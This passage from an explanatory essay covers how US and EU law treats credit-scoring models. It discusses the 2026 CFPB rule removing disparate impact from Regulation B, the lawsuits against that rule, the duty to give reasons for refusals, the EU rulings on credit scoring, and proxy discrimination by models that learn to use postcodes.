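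A justification can be persuasive without being true. Górski's comparison with judges illustrates this, since a judge's written reasons may leave out the intuition or bias that settled the case. A lender could cite local property prices to defend its use of postcodes, even if its model had learned to use postcodes as a substitute for race. Górski suggests that language models might eventually write justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts, but their fluency would make this problem worse unless someone checks the text against the credit model.

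A lender therefore needs an accurate explanation before it can honestly justify a refusal. For the credit card applicant, the explanation is that using 80% of her limits raised her estimated risk. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to argue that using so much of her limits is a fair sign of risk in her case. She could then reply that her balance is modest and that her limits are unusually low for her income.

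## What the law requires lenders to test and explain

American lenders are legally required not to discriminate and to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. In 2026 the federal government greatly narrowed the first duty and left the second unchanged. European law still forbids some unintentional discrimination, and the EU's highest court has recently strengthened the right to an explanation.

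### The 2026 change to federal lending rules

Regulation B is the set of detailed federal rules that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977, it stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit. This was the official basis for disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that replaced this statement with its opposite. The rule also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged because of their effects.

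Disparate treatment remains illegal. Under the new official commentary, this includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender therefore still breaks the law if it marks down certain postcodes to avoid Black customers, but not, as the Bureau reads the Act, if its model learned to mark down the same postcodes without anyone intending that result.

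### Whether the Act covers unintended discrimination

The Bureau's argument rests mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims, but in cases about other discrimination laws it has looked for language about consequences. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court held that these words refer to the consequences of an action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it illegal to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Bureau finds nothing in it about consequences.

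Opponents reply that another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, has no such language either. Like the credit statute, it only forbids lenders to "discriminate", yet the Court held in the same case that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that this part exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has no similar exemption. The difference is real, but Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the original prohibition, and the Court gave little explanation for its reading.

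The two sides also disagree about a punitive damages provision that tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. Opponents think this implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks the provision may refer only to degrees of intent, such as whether a violation was deliberate or reckless.

The history of the Act favours the opponents. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Bureau considers the report insufficient without support in the Act's text. Some of the Bureau's supporters add that the report came two years after Congress wrote the key words, but this argument is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976 when it added race and other characteristics. Opponents also note that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act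 to intentional discrimination. The Bureau replies that a later Congress's failure to change a law is weak evidence of what the law means.

Few appeals courts have considered whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two have accepted such claims and two have assumed, without deciding, that the Act allows them. The Bureau gives these decisions little weight because none of the courts analysed the Act's text closely.

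The CFPB also argues that the threat of disparate impact claims encourages lenders to take race into account, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents objected that the Bureau had given no examples. The Bureau has a point, since lenders do use data on race when they search for models with smaller disparities. But the models they choose usually do not have race as an input.

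Several opponents argued that disparate impact claims matter most for AI models, because intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. The Bureau answered that such claims could burden AI developers and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit. In any case, it considers the Act's limits to be Congress's choice.

Both readings are arguable, and the Bureau's does not bind the courts. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide what a statute means rather than defer to an agency. An applicant can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, but she would have to persuade a court to reject the Bureau's interpretation. NCLC opposes the rule and represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits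 against it.

### The lawsuits against the rule

The first lawsuit began on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* lists the plaintiffs as two nonprofits (the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy) and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination (BLDS and SolasAI). SolasAI also took part in the FinRegLab study.

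The plaintiffs argue that the Bureau misread the Act, allowed only 32 days for public comments and did not properly assess the costs of the change. They also claim that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, had no legal authority to issue the rule. A court could therefore strike down the rule without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

The plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them. In *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects a dispute over whether the nonprofits can do so, and notes that the same court dismissed another case by the Alliance in 2018 for failing to show harm. The companies have a stronger claim, because they say the rule reduces demand for their services. SolasAI, which has an interest in the outcome, alleges that its clients have already cut back. If that is true, some lenders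 are testing their models less.

The first group of plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. The first case was still unresolved then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

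### Where unequal effects still matter

Other federal agencies have stopped using disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In 1994, the FTC had joined the Justice Department and other agencies in stating that the Act allowed such claims. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

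But the change does not affect every kind of loan equally:

| Law | Credit covered | Disparate impact claims in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer and business credit | Not according to Regulation B, though a court could disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home improvements | Yes |
| Older federal civil rights statutes | Contracts and property | No, they require intentional discrimination |
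| State laws | Varies | Yes in some states |

HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation for housing. As NCLC explains, disparate impact claims would still be available under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision does not depend on that regulation. A lender can therefore face a disparate impact claim over its mortgage model, while the Bureau's rule excludes such a claim over its credit card model, even if both models use the same features.

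State law fills part of the gap. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law.

A Massachusetts case shows how such laws can apply to a credit model. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. One feature in Earnest's model was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this feature disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. She did not have to show that anyone had chosen the feature to harm those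 applicants. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations or on whether Earnest could have justified the feature.

State laws may limit how much lenders change in practice. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly alter their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. This is plausible for a large lender that uses the same model nationwide, but less so for one that makes only car or personal loans in states with weak laws. SolasAI's allegation suggests that some companies have already decided they can do less.

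### The duty to give reasons

The 2026 rule did not change the section of Regulation B on adverse action notices. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it denies the application, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

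The reasons a lender gives must be the ones it actually used. Under the official commentary, for example, a lender must disclose that the age of a car was a principal reason, if it was, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The Bureau applied these requirements to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use an algorithm too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't simply pick the nearest phrase from the government's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what she buys, for example, "purchasing history" may be too vague. The circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without amending Regulation B, but the Act and the regulation would still require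 lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

Accuracy is harder to define. The law treats each refusal as having a few principal reasons, but these can change with the explanation tool and the comparison group. A lender that used LIME on a complex model would have a weak case that its reasons were accurate, because LIME did poorly in FinRegLab's tests. Two lenders that used SHAP with different but reasonable comparison groups could probably both defend their reasons, even if the reasons differed.

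### Automated scoring in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The company must also tell people about the "logic involved".

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have applied these rules to credit scores. In the first, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave it a score for her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not reveal how it weighted her data, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, she might have had no right to an explanation from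 either company, because SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

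This duty is more demanding than the American one, because an American notice that lists four factors does not describe a procedure. But neither that notice nor an explanation that met this duty would show whether the model disadvantages a group.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to do this. People also have a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

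EU equality law forbids indirect discrimination by race or sex in services such as lending. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification, even if no one intended it.

### When nobody intended the proxy

The difference between a test of effects and a test of intent is clearest when a model finds a proxy by itself. In the earlier postcode example, the model used postcode as a stand-in for group, and the lender approved far fewer people from G than from H. How the law treats this lender depends on what people at the company knew and wanted:

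| What happened | If effects count | If only intent counts |
|---|---|---|
| A developer added postcode to keep out members of G | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The model learned to use postcode and nobody noticed | The lender must justify using it | Probably lawful |
| The lender noticed, but kept the model because it was more profitable | The lender must justify using it, and may lose if a comparable alternative exists | Probably lawful |
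| The lender noticed, and rejected an equally good alternative for no business reason | Probably unlawful | A court might infer intent |

The third row depends on whether knowing about a harm is the same as intending it. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that it is not. To have discriminated intentionally, the state had to have acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. The case concerned the Constitution rather than lending law, but a court could well apply the same standard to a credit model.

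A test of intent makes the list of inputs more important, because including race is strong evidence of disparate treatment, while leaving it out supports the lender's defence. When customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms did not receive customers' gender. That was a poor answer to the complaint, but it is a much better answer to a charge that the bank intended to treat women worse. The Bureau's rule therefore gives some legal force to what Gillis calls the input fallacy.

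Post hoc explanations reveal little about intent. SHAP can show that postcode accounts for most of the gap between G and H, but not why the developer included postcode or whether anyone knew its effect. An investigator would need emails, design documents and records of rejected models, the kind of records that Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep. Even complete records might not contain the answer, because people make fewer deliberate choices when a lender leaves more of the work to software. FinRegLab's XGBoost model used 652 features, and nobody needed a reason for each one.

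Comparisons of outcomes lose most, but not all, of their legal force. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the matter to the courts. A large unexplained gap between similar applicants can still support a claim that a loan officer intentionally treated them differently. This comparison is less useful against a model that doesn't take race as an input, because two people with identical files will always get the same score, even if the model uses a proxy for race.

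The new rule may also discourage lenders from looking for proxies, because testing a model creates a record of what the lender knew. Correcting a disparity could also be risky, since the commentary covers proxies intended to advantage people as well as those intended to disadvantage them. Someone could argue that a developer who changes the features to approve more members of G is using such a proxy, and the developer could respond that the finished model applies one standard to everyone. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The Bureau neither confirmed nor forbade it, and said the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

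People who favour a test of intent would argue that a lender should not be liable for differences it did not create, such as those caused by a factory closing in one postcode. Disparate impact law already allowed for this through the business justification, perhaps too generously, since no challenge to credit scores under that doctrine had succeeded by 2022. Plaintiffs may therefore lose little directly. The greater loss is probably that lenders are under less pressure to look for a fairer model before anyone sues.

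The duty to give reasons does not replace that pressure. A refused applicant in postcode 1 might receive a notice that accurately gives her location as the principal reason, which might lead her to suspect discrimination. To win a case that depends on intent, she would still have to prove that someone at the lender used her postcode because of who lived there.
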